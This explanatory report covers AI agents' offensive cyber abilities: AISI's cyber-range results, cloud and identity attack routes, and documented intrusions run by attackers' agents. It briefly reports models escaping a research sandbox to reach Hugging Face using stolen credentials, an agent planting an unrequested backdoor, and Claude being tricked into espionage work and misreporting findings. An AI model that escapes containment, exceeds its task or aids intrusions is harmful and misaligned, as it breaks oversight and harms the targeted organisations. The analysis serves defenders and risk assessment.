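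These newer results contradict the strong claim that the scaffold matters more than the model. Cochise has about an eighth as much core code as Incalmo, but with a strong model it took over the whole practice network in most runs. Happe and Cito expect the necessary scaffolding to keep shrinking as models improve. He et al. report that early developers added tools and teams of cooperating agents around a model, while some newer ones train the model itself by rewarding it for solving security puzzles. The model can then learn skills that the scaffold once had to supply.

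Some scaffolding still seems useful. Happe and Cito briefly tried mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold for programming tasks. It made a start on Game of Active Directory but didn't progress to a multi-stage compromise. They tested only one model with it, so this is weak evidence. The case for scaffolding is stronger for small models, which Incalmo's specialised scaffold helped considerably. Criminals might prefer small models because they can run them on their own computers without a provider watching.

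Game of Active Directory may also have become too easy to show how much the scaffold matters. It is a flat network, with no internal barriers, and it has many common weaknesses. Happe and Cito compare it to the network of a badly maintained small or medium-sized company. Once a simple scaffold can take all three domains, there is little room to measure improvement from a better one. A better scaffold might still make a difference in a network with internal barriers and fewer weaknesses.

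*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) still argues for elaborate scaffolds. It compares its broad coverage of attack techniques with Cochise's early success at compromising accounts, an outdated standard now that Cochise has taken over whole domains. Its safety argument is more convincing because its scaffold enforces limits on destructive actions in code that the model can't change. Cochise also has a safeguard. It runs on a separate computer from the one where the agent enters its commands, so the agent can't alter its own records.

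Reliability remains a problem with either approach. In Netidee's *How We Got Here?* (2026), Happe writes that a system which succeeds brilliantly one time in ten isn't much use to a professional tester. Two months later, Cochise with the newer models still compromised all three domains in only three of five runs. A criminal with several possible targets might accept that failure rate, especially when compromising an account costs less than a dollar.

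## How far do the strongest models get in government-built company networks?

AISI's results are the best public record of what the strongest models can do, because its ranges are harder than Game of Active Directory and it tests some models before their release. During 2026 it reported on three ranges. The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended company network. Cooling Tower includes industrial control systems. Zero Energy is a company network with much stronger defences, and AISI planted no route to the objective in it.

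### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones covers a whole intrusion in 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Mythos Preview completed all the steps in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished.

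These averages make both models look closer to a full solve than they were. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had one try at each, an average of 22 steps would mean a success rate of about 97.6% per step and full solves in 46% of runs. An average of 16 steps would mean about 95.3% per step and full solves in 22% of runs. Both models finished less often than that. Ten runs per model are too few to be sure, but a few steps that were much harder than the others would produce this kind of shortfall.

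Mythos Preview did better on puzzles, solving 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had solved any of those before April 2025.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. Mythos Preview failed it in April after getting stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so AISI learned little about how well the model could attack the operational technology itself.

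OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, so by mid-May two companies had models that could sometimes take over this network unaided. The news site gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, from mid-May, gives 3 of 10. Ten runs are too few to distinguish either score from Mythos Preview's in April.

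In May, AISI also tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, according to results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

The rise from three solves to six is weak evidence of progress. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time by chance. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because the earlier checkpoint couldn't get through the range's ordinary IT systems.

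### What a larger token budget buys

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run in its April tests. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached that limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more tokens.

Stronger models seem to benefit more from a large token budget. Weaker models tend to use the extra tokens repeating an error, while stronger ones are more likely to abandon an approach that isn't working and try another.

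AISI's results fit this explanation. In a chart that The Decoder reproduced, GPT-4o's progress on The Last Ones flattens early, while that of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber climbs steeply after the first million tokens. AISI stopped GPT-4o's runs at 10 million tokens, so it might have improved later, though nothing in the curve suggests this. A test with a small token budget therefore hides much of the difference between an old model and a new one.

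### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. Evaluators give a model tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its success rate, which usually falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. Comparing the horizons of successive models gives a doubling time, the number of months the horizon takes to double.

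According to the website Tokenfeed, AISI first estimated a doubling time of eight months and revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026. The difference is large because doublings compound. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D months, then after t months it is:

H = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

The horizon grows 2.8 times in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9 times if it doubles every 4.7 months. The Last Ones has an estimated length of 20 hours. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks of that length takes 4.3 doublings, or nearly three years at the slower rate and about 20 months at the faster one.

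These figures show the direction of progress, but they are poor predictors of when a model will be able to take over a particular network. The human times are imprecise, and measurements are sparsest for the task lengths most relevant to a company-wide intrusion. The horizon also depends on the token limit and on the success rate that evaluators choose. Solving The Last Ones six times in ten does not establish that a model has a 20-hour horizon, because one network may happen to suit its strengths.

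Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts of models' progress during the year and sees no evidence of a slowdown. Models also soon beat AISI's next range.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

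The network has three Active Directory forests, for the corporate office, systems management, and research and development. Since the forest is the main security boundary in Active Directory, an intruder who takes over the office accounts should not automatically control the research accounts. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other protections, including single sign-on, endpoint protection, signed or encrypted traffic between internal machines, and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

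Calder Freight has a single forest, and its administrator Omar signed in to an ordinary business server, a mistake that a dedicated workstation is meant to prevent. Zero Energy is better defended in these respects than both Calder and the practice networks that university researchers used.

Zero Energy also had a different purpose, which AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes as testing whether models can find and use a route into a network whose designers had already considered the likely threats. AISI put a route in The Last Ones, so it knows that a model that fails there has missed something, whereas a failure on Zero Energy could have meant that there was no route to find.

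Each agent started on a Linux machine with access to the network but no domain credentials. It had to gain administrative control of the research domain's Windows systems and prove it by recovering a secret belonging to the domain's built-in administrator account. AISI gave it only the objective. It had no internet access, so it couldn't look anything up or download tools during the run.

AISI tested three OpenAI models. The table gives the median time and cost of a full solve.

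| Model | Full solves | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

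GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on this range, so its true success rate there is probably above 74%. This is far more reliable than any result AISI had reported on The Last Ones, a much easier network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote when the results came out, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Many headlines used the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of the median time and cost. Some coverage also compared the five hours spent breaking into the network with the five months people had spent building it. As Thesis9 points out, that comparison does not show how long human attackers would need.

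The $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra cost would pay for less than two hours of a human penetration tester's time at typical rates. The model needed about 40% of the money and a little over a third of the time that its predecessor did. An attacker who could use it this way could try many networks for the price of one professional test.

A larger token budget can't explain most of the improvement since April, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million AISI allowed on The Last Ones that month. But the model still needed a large budget. The median figures work out at about $2.30 per million tokens, so even the $50 run probably used around 20 million. A test limited to 10 million tokens would have recorded no successes, even though the model succeeded in every run.

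### Finding a route that nobody planted

AISI was struck that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built tools or repaired broken ones. According to Zorz, AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

This differs greatly from the university studies, where agents often relied on prepared attacks or lost track of what they had found. In Zero Energy, the models had to keep up work closer to security research for many hours, using knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography.

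A company like Calder could find the route from Dana's laptop by mapping its permissions, but the map would not show a route that depends on an unknown weakness in a service. Removing excess permissions would still help, because an intruder would have fewer easy routes and less to gain from each machine. But the company could no longer safely assume that an intruder who finds no easy route will stop.

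GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero, a gap that would have been hard to predict from tests of single tasks. On Irregular's network attack tasks, Astra averaged 100% and Sol averaged 94%. (An earlier assessment by Irregular had put Sol at 98%, so part of that small gap may be noise.) A small advantage on each step may have compounded over a long route, as in the simple model of 32 equal steps. Zero Energy may also have required an ability to do original research that the single tasks didn't measure.

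### The conditions of the test

AISI tested all three models without the training and filters that normally make them refuse to help with hacking, so its results do not show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% matters because an attacker can rephrase a request and try again. But to carry out an intrusion, an attacker would need the model to keep complying for hours, and OpenAI applies stricter limits and closer monitoring to accounts it considers risky.

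The results matter most where those safeguards are weak or absent. OpenAI gives approved security professionals a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses less, with monitoring still in place. Someone who stole the model, or downloaded a future open-weight model of similar ability, could run it without any monitoring.

Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but no security operations team, and no person or AI system responded to alerts. This is probably the most important difference from a well-run company. The median run took 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42, which would give a team on duty a long time to notice something odd, but AISI's test can't show whether it would.

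Irregular's results suggest that stealth did not improve from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. On Irregular's evasion tasks, which test whether a model can avoid detection, Astra averaged 52% and Sol averaged 51%, even though Astra solved Zero Energy every time and Sol never did. These are single tasks and may not predict how much detectable activity an agent would produce over a whole day, but they are a reason not to assume that the Astra models would do as well against active defenders.

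AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections called virtualization-based security, because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps sign-in secrets in an isolated part of the computer so that an intruder who controls the machine can't simply read them. This is a significant omission because stealing credentials is central to most lateral movement. AISI would have to repeat the test with Credential Guard on to find out how much its absence affected the results.

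The machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of November. This makes the test easier than an attack on a fully updated network but not unrealistic, because any company that takes more than two months to install updates would be in the same position.

AISI also misconfigured the network, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models still had no credentials, but AISI says they effectively started from a position of assumed breach. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the models could break in from outside, and an unreliable guide to how well the network's internal divisions would have held. They are still good evidence of what the models can do once they can reach a company's internal services, which is where an intruder on Dana's laptop would begin.

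Other differences could have made the task easier or harder. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks, so an agent has less to explore and fewer machines to confuse it, but also fewer ways in. It has no cloud services, which AISI acknowledges is unusual today. It also has no real users, so an agent has nobody to deceive and none of the forgotten permissions and old systems that build up over years. The route at Calder consisted entirely of such leftovers, so an agent that can take over Zero Energy may find a network that has them easier.

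AISI did not ask the agents to find valuable research, copy it out of the network, keep their access or cause damage. Recovering the administrator's secret is a large step toward any of those goals, since it gives control of every account in the research domain. But the remaining steps might raise alarms that the earlier ones did not.

### A floor, not a ceiling

According to Thesis9, AISI says readers should treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable because a perfect score doesn't show how much harder a network the model could have handled. AISI also thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker.

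Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) also argues that testing a model without its scaffold understates the danger, because the software and tools around the model and its freedom to act matter too. The report follows models through seven stages, from studying the target to controlling its domain, and reports that a leading model can complete all of them against a real network without help. Booz Allen sells cyber defence and the report urges the American government to invest more in it, so its findings are weaker evidence than AISI's tests. The argument about scaffolds is still reasonable, given how much they improved the results of earlier models.

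These results are a floor for the models' ability, but not for their chance of success against a real company. GPT-6.2 Astra can do at least what it did twelve times in Zero Energy, but it might take over a smaller share of real networks with similar designs. A response team, Credential Guard, recent updates and correct configuration would each make the task harder. Together they might reduce the success rate to well below 100%, even if AISI has underestimated the model.

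There is a similar disagreement over the word "hardened", which appears in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI puts a model in Critical, its highest category of cyber risk, if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working attacks for them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

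Constantin reports that AISI's results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the Critical level. Irregular, however, concluded that the abilities it saw in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. These conclusions can both be right because the targets differed. Many of Irregular's challenges involve breaking into particular products, while Zero Energy is a whole network in which a weakness in one system can help an attacker with another. Zero Energy also lacked a Windows protection and had nobody monitoring it, so it was not fully hardened. The models clearly met the part of OpenAI's second test that concerns a new attack with only a goal to start from, but whether the target was hardened enough is still open to dispute.

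NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published alongside the results, describes the models' progress as changing the risks for all organisations and urges them to review their risk assessments. This advice seems right even if the models would fail against the best-defended companies, because most of the uncertainty concerns defences that many organisations lack. For example, Zero Energy had no security operations team, but that is little reassurance to a firm that doesn't have one either.

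AISI plans to test other companies' models on the range, which would show whether OpenAI's are unusual. The next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it, so that AISI can measure breaking in and moving around inside separately.

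## Can agents cross between office networks, cloud services and identity providers?

Zero Energy has no cloud services, so even a perfect score there doesn't directly show whether an agent could get into Calder Freight's cloud email and payroll. Omar's account controls the office domain but doesn't automatically control those cloud services. How far an intruder could get with it depends on how Calder has connected its office network to the cloud.

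### What joins the office to the cloud

Calder synchronises its accounts from Active Directory to the identity provider, so when Dana changes her password in the office, the new one soon works in the cloud too. The same happens if an intruder who controls the domain changes her password.

With single sign-on, an employee doesn't need a separate password for every service. She logs in to the identity provider, which sends a service such as payroll a signed statement of who she is. The service accepts the statement and never receives her password. Anyone who takes over her session with the identity provider may therefore be able to open every service that accepts those statements.

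Programs can't approve a sign-in on a phone, so companies give them access in other ways. Calder's billing program, which runs on a rented cloud server, uses a role that lets it read invoices. A role is a set of permissions that a program or person takes on for a limited time. The cloud provider gives the server a temporary credential for the role, so nobody has to save a password there, but an intruder who controls the server can use the role too.

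Calder's backup script is older and uses a stored key, a long-lived credential saved in a file. The script runs on the reporting server, and its key opens the company's cloud storage. The intruder who reached that server with Dana's rights could have used the key without Omar's session.

Providers can also trust each other's identities. Calder's cloud provider lets anyone in the Engineers group control the rented servers, and the identity provider keeps the group's membership list. A help-desk worker who can add people to the group can therefore take control of the servers, even though the help desk isn't on any list of cloud administrators. An AI agent with credentials for several services creates a similar connection between them.

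All of these add links to Calder's permission graph, and they are easy to miss because each service keeps its own records. *Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark* (Yavin, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who is identified by an email address in the identity provider and by a shortened name in a cloud role. Neither system records that both names belong to the same person.

### Why a permission can matter more than a connection

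On an office network, a password for the reporting server is useless on a laptop that can't connect to that server. Many cloud services, however, accept requests from anywhere on the internet and decide what to allow by checking the credential and its permissions. A firewall around Calder's database would not help if the intruder could use an account to have the cloud provider copy the database somewhere else. Some permissions let their holder change permissions, so an intruder with limited access can grant themselves more. Connections still matter because companies often keep databases on private cloud networks, and some restrict where staff can sign in from.

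Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives several reasons why clouds may suit agents. A program can do almost everything a person can do in a cloud, using commands with a regular structure. An agent can also query the cloud to learn which resources exist and what its account may do with them, whereas in an office network it has to infer much of this from scans and files. Finally, an agent using a valid credential looks like the credential's owner.

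A small experiment shows why checking permissions alone won't reveal that last problem. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (Elsharkawy, 2026) compared 207 pairs of events in AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The two events in each pair had identical permissions, but one happened in suspicious circumstances. A scoring model given only the permissions scored both events the same. A model also given the activity logs ranked the suspicious event higher in 200 pairs, but the correct scores came from a formula that already counted unusual sign-ins and timing, which makes this result less impressive. The first model's failure is more useful to know about, since a permission allows the same things whoever uses it.

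### Reasoning about permissions

An agent has to recognise that a route through several services exists before it can follow it. Yavin's team, at the Israeli company Sola Security, tested this with 50 questions about a live company environment. The data came from eight platforms: AWS, Google Cloud, Okta, Azure AD, Google Workspace, GitHub, the database service MongoDB Atlas and the personnel system HiBob. Okta and Azure AD are identity providers. Azure AD is Microsoft's cloud service and, despite its name, is separate from the Active Directory on Calder's office servers.

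In one question, the agent has to find which former employees can still get into AWS. It has to look up who left in HiBob's records, match them to their Okta accounts and follow those accounts to AWS. It does this by writing database queries, reading the results and writing more queries. The task is defensive, and the agent doesn't attack anything.

The agent answered each question five times. Two language models graded every answer as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0), and the most common of the ten grades became the score. The researchers also varied the information they gave the agent in advance, which could include the layout of the data tables, a map of how identities on different platforms relate, and examples of earlier questions with working queries. The table shows the average scores.

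| Information supplied | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Layouts | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Layouts and map | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Layouts and examples | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Opus got the best score, 0.78, which includes partial credit. It got 60% of the questions fully right, 36% partly right and 4% wrong. With no information supplied, it got 44% fully right.

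Models were better at noticing a problem than at identifying exactly who was involved. When given all the information, Opus scored 0.94 on the main verdict, such as whether any former employees still had access. A partly correct answer may be good enough for an intruder, who needs only one working account, but a defender who has to close every old account needs the complete list.

Yavin and colleagues conclude that the models reason well about security but need to be given the relations between identities. Supplying everything raised Opus's score by about a third, and agents needed roughly 70% fewer queries. The researchers credit the map with the largest gains, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. Adding the map raised scores by 2 to 6 points out of 100, or one to three questions on the 50-question test, and the examples helped every model slightly more. Opus linked the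 platforms' records slightly less accurately with layouts and the map than with layouts alone.

The examples show how earlier queries linked one platform to another, so they may have taught the models some of the same relations. The results therefore seem to show that models do better when told how the data fits together, but not that the map is crucial. Sola sells an agent that uses the map, so it has an interest in the stronger claim. The paper also gives two best scores for GPT-5.5, 0.69 and 0.74. The percentages behind the higher score fit 43 questions, not 50, which may explain the difference.

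Sola's earlier test, *Sola-Visibility-ISPM* (Engelberg, Koutsyi and colleagues, 2026), had questions about one platform at a time. The agent got 77% of the 77 questions fully right, compared with a best result of 60% on the later test. Having to combine platforms probably explains some of the drop, but the two figures don't show how much, because the questions were different and human experts graded the earlier answers.

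Even the later test mostly involves short routes. Half of its questions need at most one link between data tables, and only three questions need three or more. Sola had also already collected the data from all eight platforms and given the agent permission to read it, an advantage an intruder would lack.

The runs with no information supplied, which scored 0.53 to 0.58, are therefore the closest to an intruder's position, but these scores probably still overstate how well an intruder would do. Newer models, such as the two Astra models, might do better.

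### Attacks inside one cloud

In April 2026, Unit 42 had AI agents attack an isolated Google Cloud environment where its researchers had planted weaknesses. Its system, Zealot, has a supervising agent that gives tasks to three specialist agents, which handle networks, web applications and cloud permissions. The researchers put Zealot on a machine in the environment and told it to copy sensitive data out of BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large datasets, but didn't tell it how.

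Zealot found a second private network connected to its own, broke into a web application there and obtained the credential of the service account that the application's machine used. This account had much broader permissions than the first one Zealot had captured. The new account still couldn't read the protected data directly, but it could export the data to new storage and change who had access to the copy. Zealot used both permissions to complete the task.

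The network connection mattered in this attack because it led to a more privileged account. The last barrier was that this account lacked permission to read the data directly, but its other permissions together gave it the same access. A reviewer who checked only for the read permission would have thought the account was safe.

Zealot's network agent sometimes got stuck scanning an irrelevant machine, and a person had to intervene. Zealot also did things nobody had asked for, such as setting up a way back into a machine it had compromised. Unit 42 describes a successful attack but doesn't give a success rate or name the models. The test shows that agents could complete this kind of route by early 2026, but not how reliably they could do it in a cloud without planted weaknesses.

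AI developers also test models on cloud tasks. OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which reports the model's safety tests, includes 15 scenarios on practice networks. One scenario takes place in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where the model has to break into a web application, steal valid credentials and change access rules to move further. GPT-5.3-Codex and the three older models in the comparison all passed.

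OpenAI gave each model 16 tries and counted a single success as a pass. A model that succeeds in one try out of ten would therefore pass about 81% of the time. The result shows that all four models could complete the task, but not that any of them could do so reliably.

### The Marimo intrusion

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026), from the security company Sysdig, describes a real attack on 10 May 2026 that began at a Marimo notebook server, where people write and run code through a web page. The intruder got in through a publicly known flaw and finished by copying an internal database.

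| Time since first connection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | The intruder began collecting credentials on the notebook server |
| 62 min 47 s | They first used a stolen cloud credential in AWS |
| 63 min 8 s | They began retrieving a stored key from AWS |
| 66 min 46 s | They used the key to sign in to a gateway server |
| 68 min 39 s | The last recorded step in copying the database began |

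The attack's timeline runs to about 69 minutes, although Clark says it took under an hour. There was little to see during the 48 minutes between the end of the notebook session and the intruder's first use of AWS. Everything after that first use took about six minutes.

The intruder used credentials stored on each system to reach the next. The notebook server had cloud credentials, AWS had the key to the gateway server, and the gateway server had the database password. Removing any one of these credentials, or limiting what it could open, might have blocked this route.

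Clark infers that an agent ran the later stages because the commands seemed to adapt to earlier results, their output was formatted for a program to read, and one contained a planning note. This evidence is persuasive but indirect, and it does little to identify who or what broke into the notebook server. Clark doesn't identify the victim or say whether the system was a decoy. One recorded success also can't show how many similar attempts failed.

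Other cases suggest that this was not a one-off. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes a separate attack on 29 May that also began at a Marimo notebook and reached the credentials for a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run applications together. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion that involved eight AWS identities in four accounts over 16 days. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a case from the security company Sygnia in which a lone attacker with AI agents compromised a cloud target in 72 hours. These timings are hard to compare because the targets and objectives differed.

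### From one environment to another

Researchers have measured very little about how often an agent can start in the office network, get through the identity provider and take control of cloud services, which is what would matter most at Calder. Zero Energy has no cloud, Zealot had no office network, and the Sola benchmarks involve no attack.

The closest test in OpenAI's February system card is a scenario called Financial Capital. The model has to manipulate accounts in a directory, reuse valid accounts to move between systems, and obtain credentials from cloud storage. GPT-5.3-Codex and the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed, but two models released between them failed. This pattern could be chance, since one success in 16 tries was enough to pass. OpenAI's short description doesn't make clear whether the directory and the cloud shared identities, so the scenario may not have tested the connections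 that make Calder's environment hybrid.

Another of the 15 scenarios, Coffee Roasters, starts with a web application and leads into Active Directory. All four models passed it. The scenario crosses from a public website into an office network, but an agent that can do this may not be able to get from an office network into a cloud account.

Results on newer models don't show whether agents can cross between these environments. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of ten long scenarios, but gives no separate figures for cloud or hybrid environments.

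Agents have crossed between organisations at least once. OpenAI disclosed that its models escaped from a research test environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, partly by using stolen credentials. Securonix's *In AI, No One Can Hear the Sandbox Scream* adds that the models collected cloud and cluster credentials and then reached Hugging Face's internal clusters. The incident doesn't show how often agents would succeed against an ordinary company.

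### What office results imply for the cloud

On-premises tests support some inferences about the cloud. An agent that can track credentials for 15 hours and work out how unfamiliar systems fit together has skills that would help it there. If it took over Calder's office domain, it could also reset the passwords of synchronised accounts, and would probably get into the cloud services of any employee who signs in with only a password.

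Success rates measured separately on office networks and cloud services don't establish how often an agent can cross from one to the other. Suppose an agent takes over Calder's domain in nine attempts out of ten, and reaches the payroll data in nine out of ten attempts that start with a suitable cloud credential. Its chance of doing both is 81% only if control of the domain always leads to such a credential. If it does so half the time, the chance falls to about 40%. It could be far lower if Calder keeps its cloud administrators' accounts separate from the office network and makes them sign in with a physical security key.

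An agent's chances also depend on the type of weakness. A cloud provider can fix a flaw in its own service for every customer at once, so agents with the research skill that the Astra models showed on Zero Energy may find fewer flaws to exploit there. But the provider can't decide for Calder whether the billing program needs access to the payroll records. Customers can mistakenly grant access that a program doesn't need, and Zealot's results suggest that agents can exploit such mistakes.

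An agent's failure in an office network test is not very reassuring either. An agent that never reaches Omar's account might still read the backup key on the reporting server and use it to open Calder's cloud storage without touching a domain controller.

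## What have attackers' agents done in real intrusions?

In the Marimo intrusion, Clark had to infer from the commands that an agent was involved. Other investigators have had more direct evidence, including the instructions attackers typed and the records their agents kept. In the cases below, a person wanted to break in and used agents to do much of the work, whereas nobody told the models that reached Hugging Face to attack it.

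### Approving steps and setting goals

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

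The operators gave Claude a target and falsely said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing the target's defences. Their software split each intrusion into small jobs, which looked like routine security work, and passed them to separate copies of Claude.

Inside a network, Claude found internal services, collected credentials, tried them on databases and other systems, and worked out which systems each one gave access to. The operators didn't tell it where to look, but they approved the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and the choice of data to take.

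Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract a database, with five to twenty minutes of human review. A person spent roughly one minute for every 18 to 30 minutes Claude worked, so a small team could supervise many intrusions at once.

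However, Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because a person has to check each claim.

A year later, Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* described a ransomware case in which an attacker's agents took over much of a company's network in less than ten hours. After the attacker got in through a public entry point, the agents mapped the network and searched for passwords and tokens left in the company's code. Some of these gave access to the system that held the company's most powerful credentials. The attacker then misused the company's software build system to obtain cloud keys, and used those keys to run more work on the company's AI services at the company's expense.

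Unit 42 describes one failed step, in which the attacker tried to hide a backdoor among the files that define the company's cloud systems. A rule against unapproved changes blocked the attempt.

According to Unit 42, human teams would normally need about two weeks for an attack on this scale, though nobody timed people on the same network. Ten hours is about 1/34 of that time if it means two calendar weeks, or 1/8 if it means ten eight-hour working days, so the saving is large either way.

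Unit 42 calls the breach autonomous but also says the attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. Unit 42 doesn't list those decisions, so it is hard to tell whether the attacker approved each stage, as the spies in Anthropic's report did, or mostly watched.

### Taking over from a human intruder

Unit 42 researchers Dekel and Fakterman tracked more than ten campaigns from July to September 2026 in which a person broke in first and then handed over to an agent (*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, 2026). The victims included government, logistics, hospitality, manufacturing and education organisations, according to Faisal's *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (2026). In every campaign, the attackers first took control of a web server through a flaw in a web application.

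In these campaigns, a person supplied the foothold and made the strategic choices, such as targeting the payment system. The agent then explored the network, collected credentials, gained higher permissions and moved laterally. The campaigns closely resemble assumed-breach tests.

The agents recovered from some failures. One tried five privilege escalation methods in turn, and built an exploit on the compromised machine when ready-made ones didn't work. At an American hospitality and gaming company, an agent obtained a cloud server's credential after its first attempt failed, searched 20 AWS services and went directly to storage that seemed to hold payment data. Another agent used stolen credentials to move from a Linux server to a Windows server, then spent 26 minutes installing backdoors in more than 40 locations.

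The typical gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds when the agent was. But campaigns don't get shorter by the same proportion. One lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands, which would take about three hours at 1.4 seconds each. The rest of the time was probably spent on slower commands and waiting for the model or a person.

### Many targets at once

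Because agents' work costs little, attackers can also target more organisations. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes a campaign that used Cairn, an open-source framework for running AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), the attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and Unit 42 found unauthorised access or data retrieval at ten.

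The operators chose the targets and goals, sometimes supplied earlier research, and could step in while Cairn worked. Operations lasted from about 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. At a semiconductor company, Unit 42 found unauthorised administrator accounts on a production system. At an American teachers' union, the agents reached more than a million member records, although Unit 42 couldn't confirm that they copied all of them. The attackers mostly exploited basic mistakes, such as weak or default passwords.

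Unit 42 thinks one person or a small group ran the whole campaign. It has moderate confidence that the purpose was intelligence collection connected to China, but has not confirmed that the Chinese government was involved.

The most widely reported framework is ARTEX, a free AI penetration testing system. Its main agent directs planners and workers, and they all share a record of facts, findings and goals. CrowdStrike, an American security company, describes in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) how a group it links to China used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model.

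Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations. It says CrowdStrike saw attacks from one server on organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. The group carried out extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and got into an interior ministry in the Middle East.

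In *ARTEX at Scale*, Trent (2026) reports that the human operator's instructions included extracting domain administrators' passwords and checking which machines had endpoint protection. At a pharmaceutical company, the operator told the agents to find Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike's software. At Calder, such an instruction would lead agents away from Dana's laptop, which is well protected, and towards any old server that the IT team had forgotten to cover.

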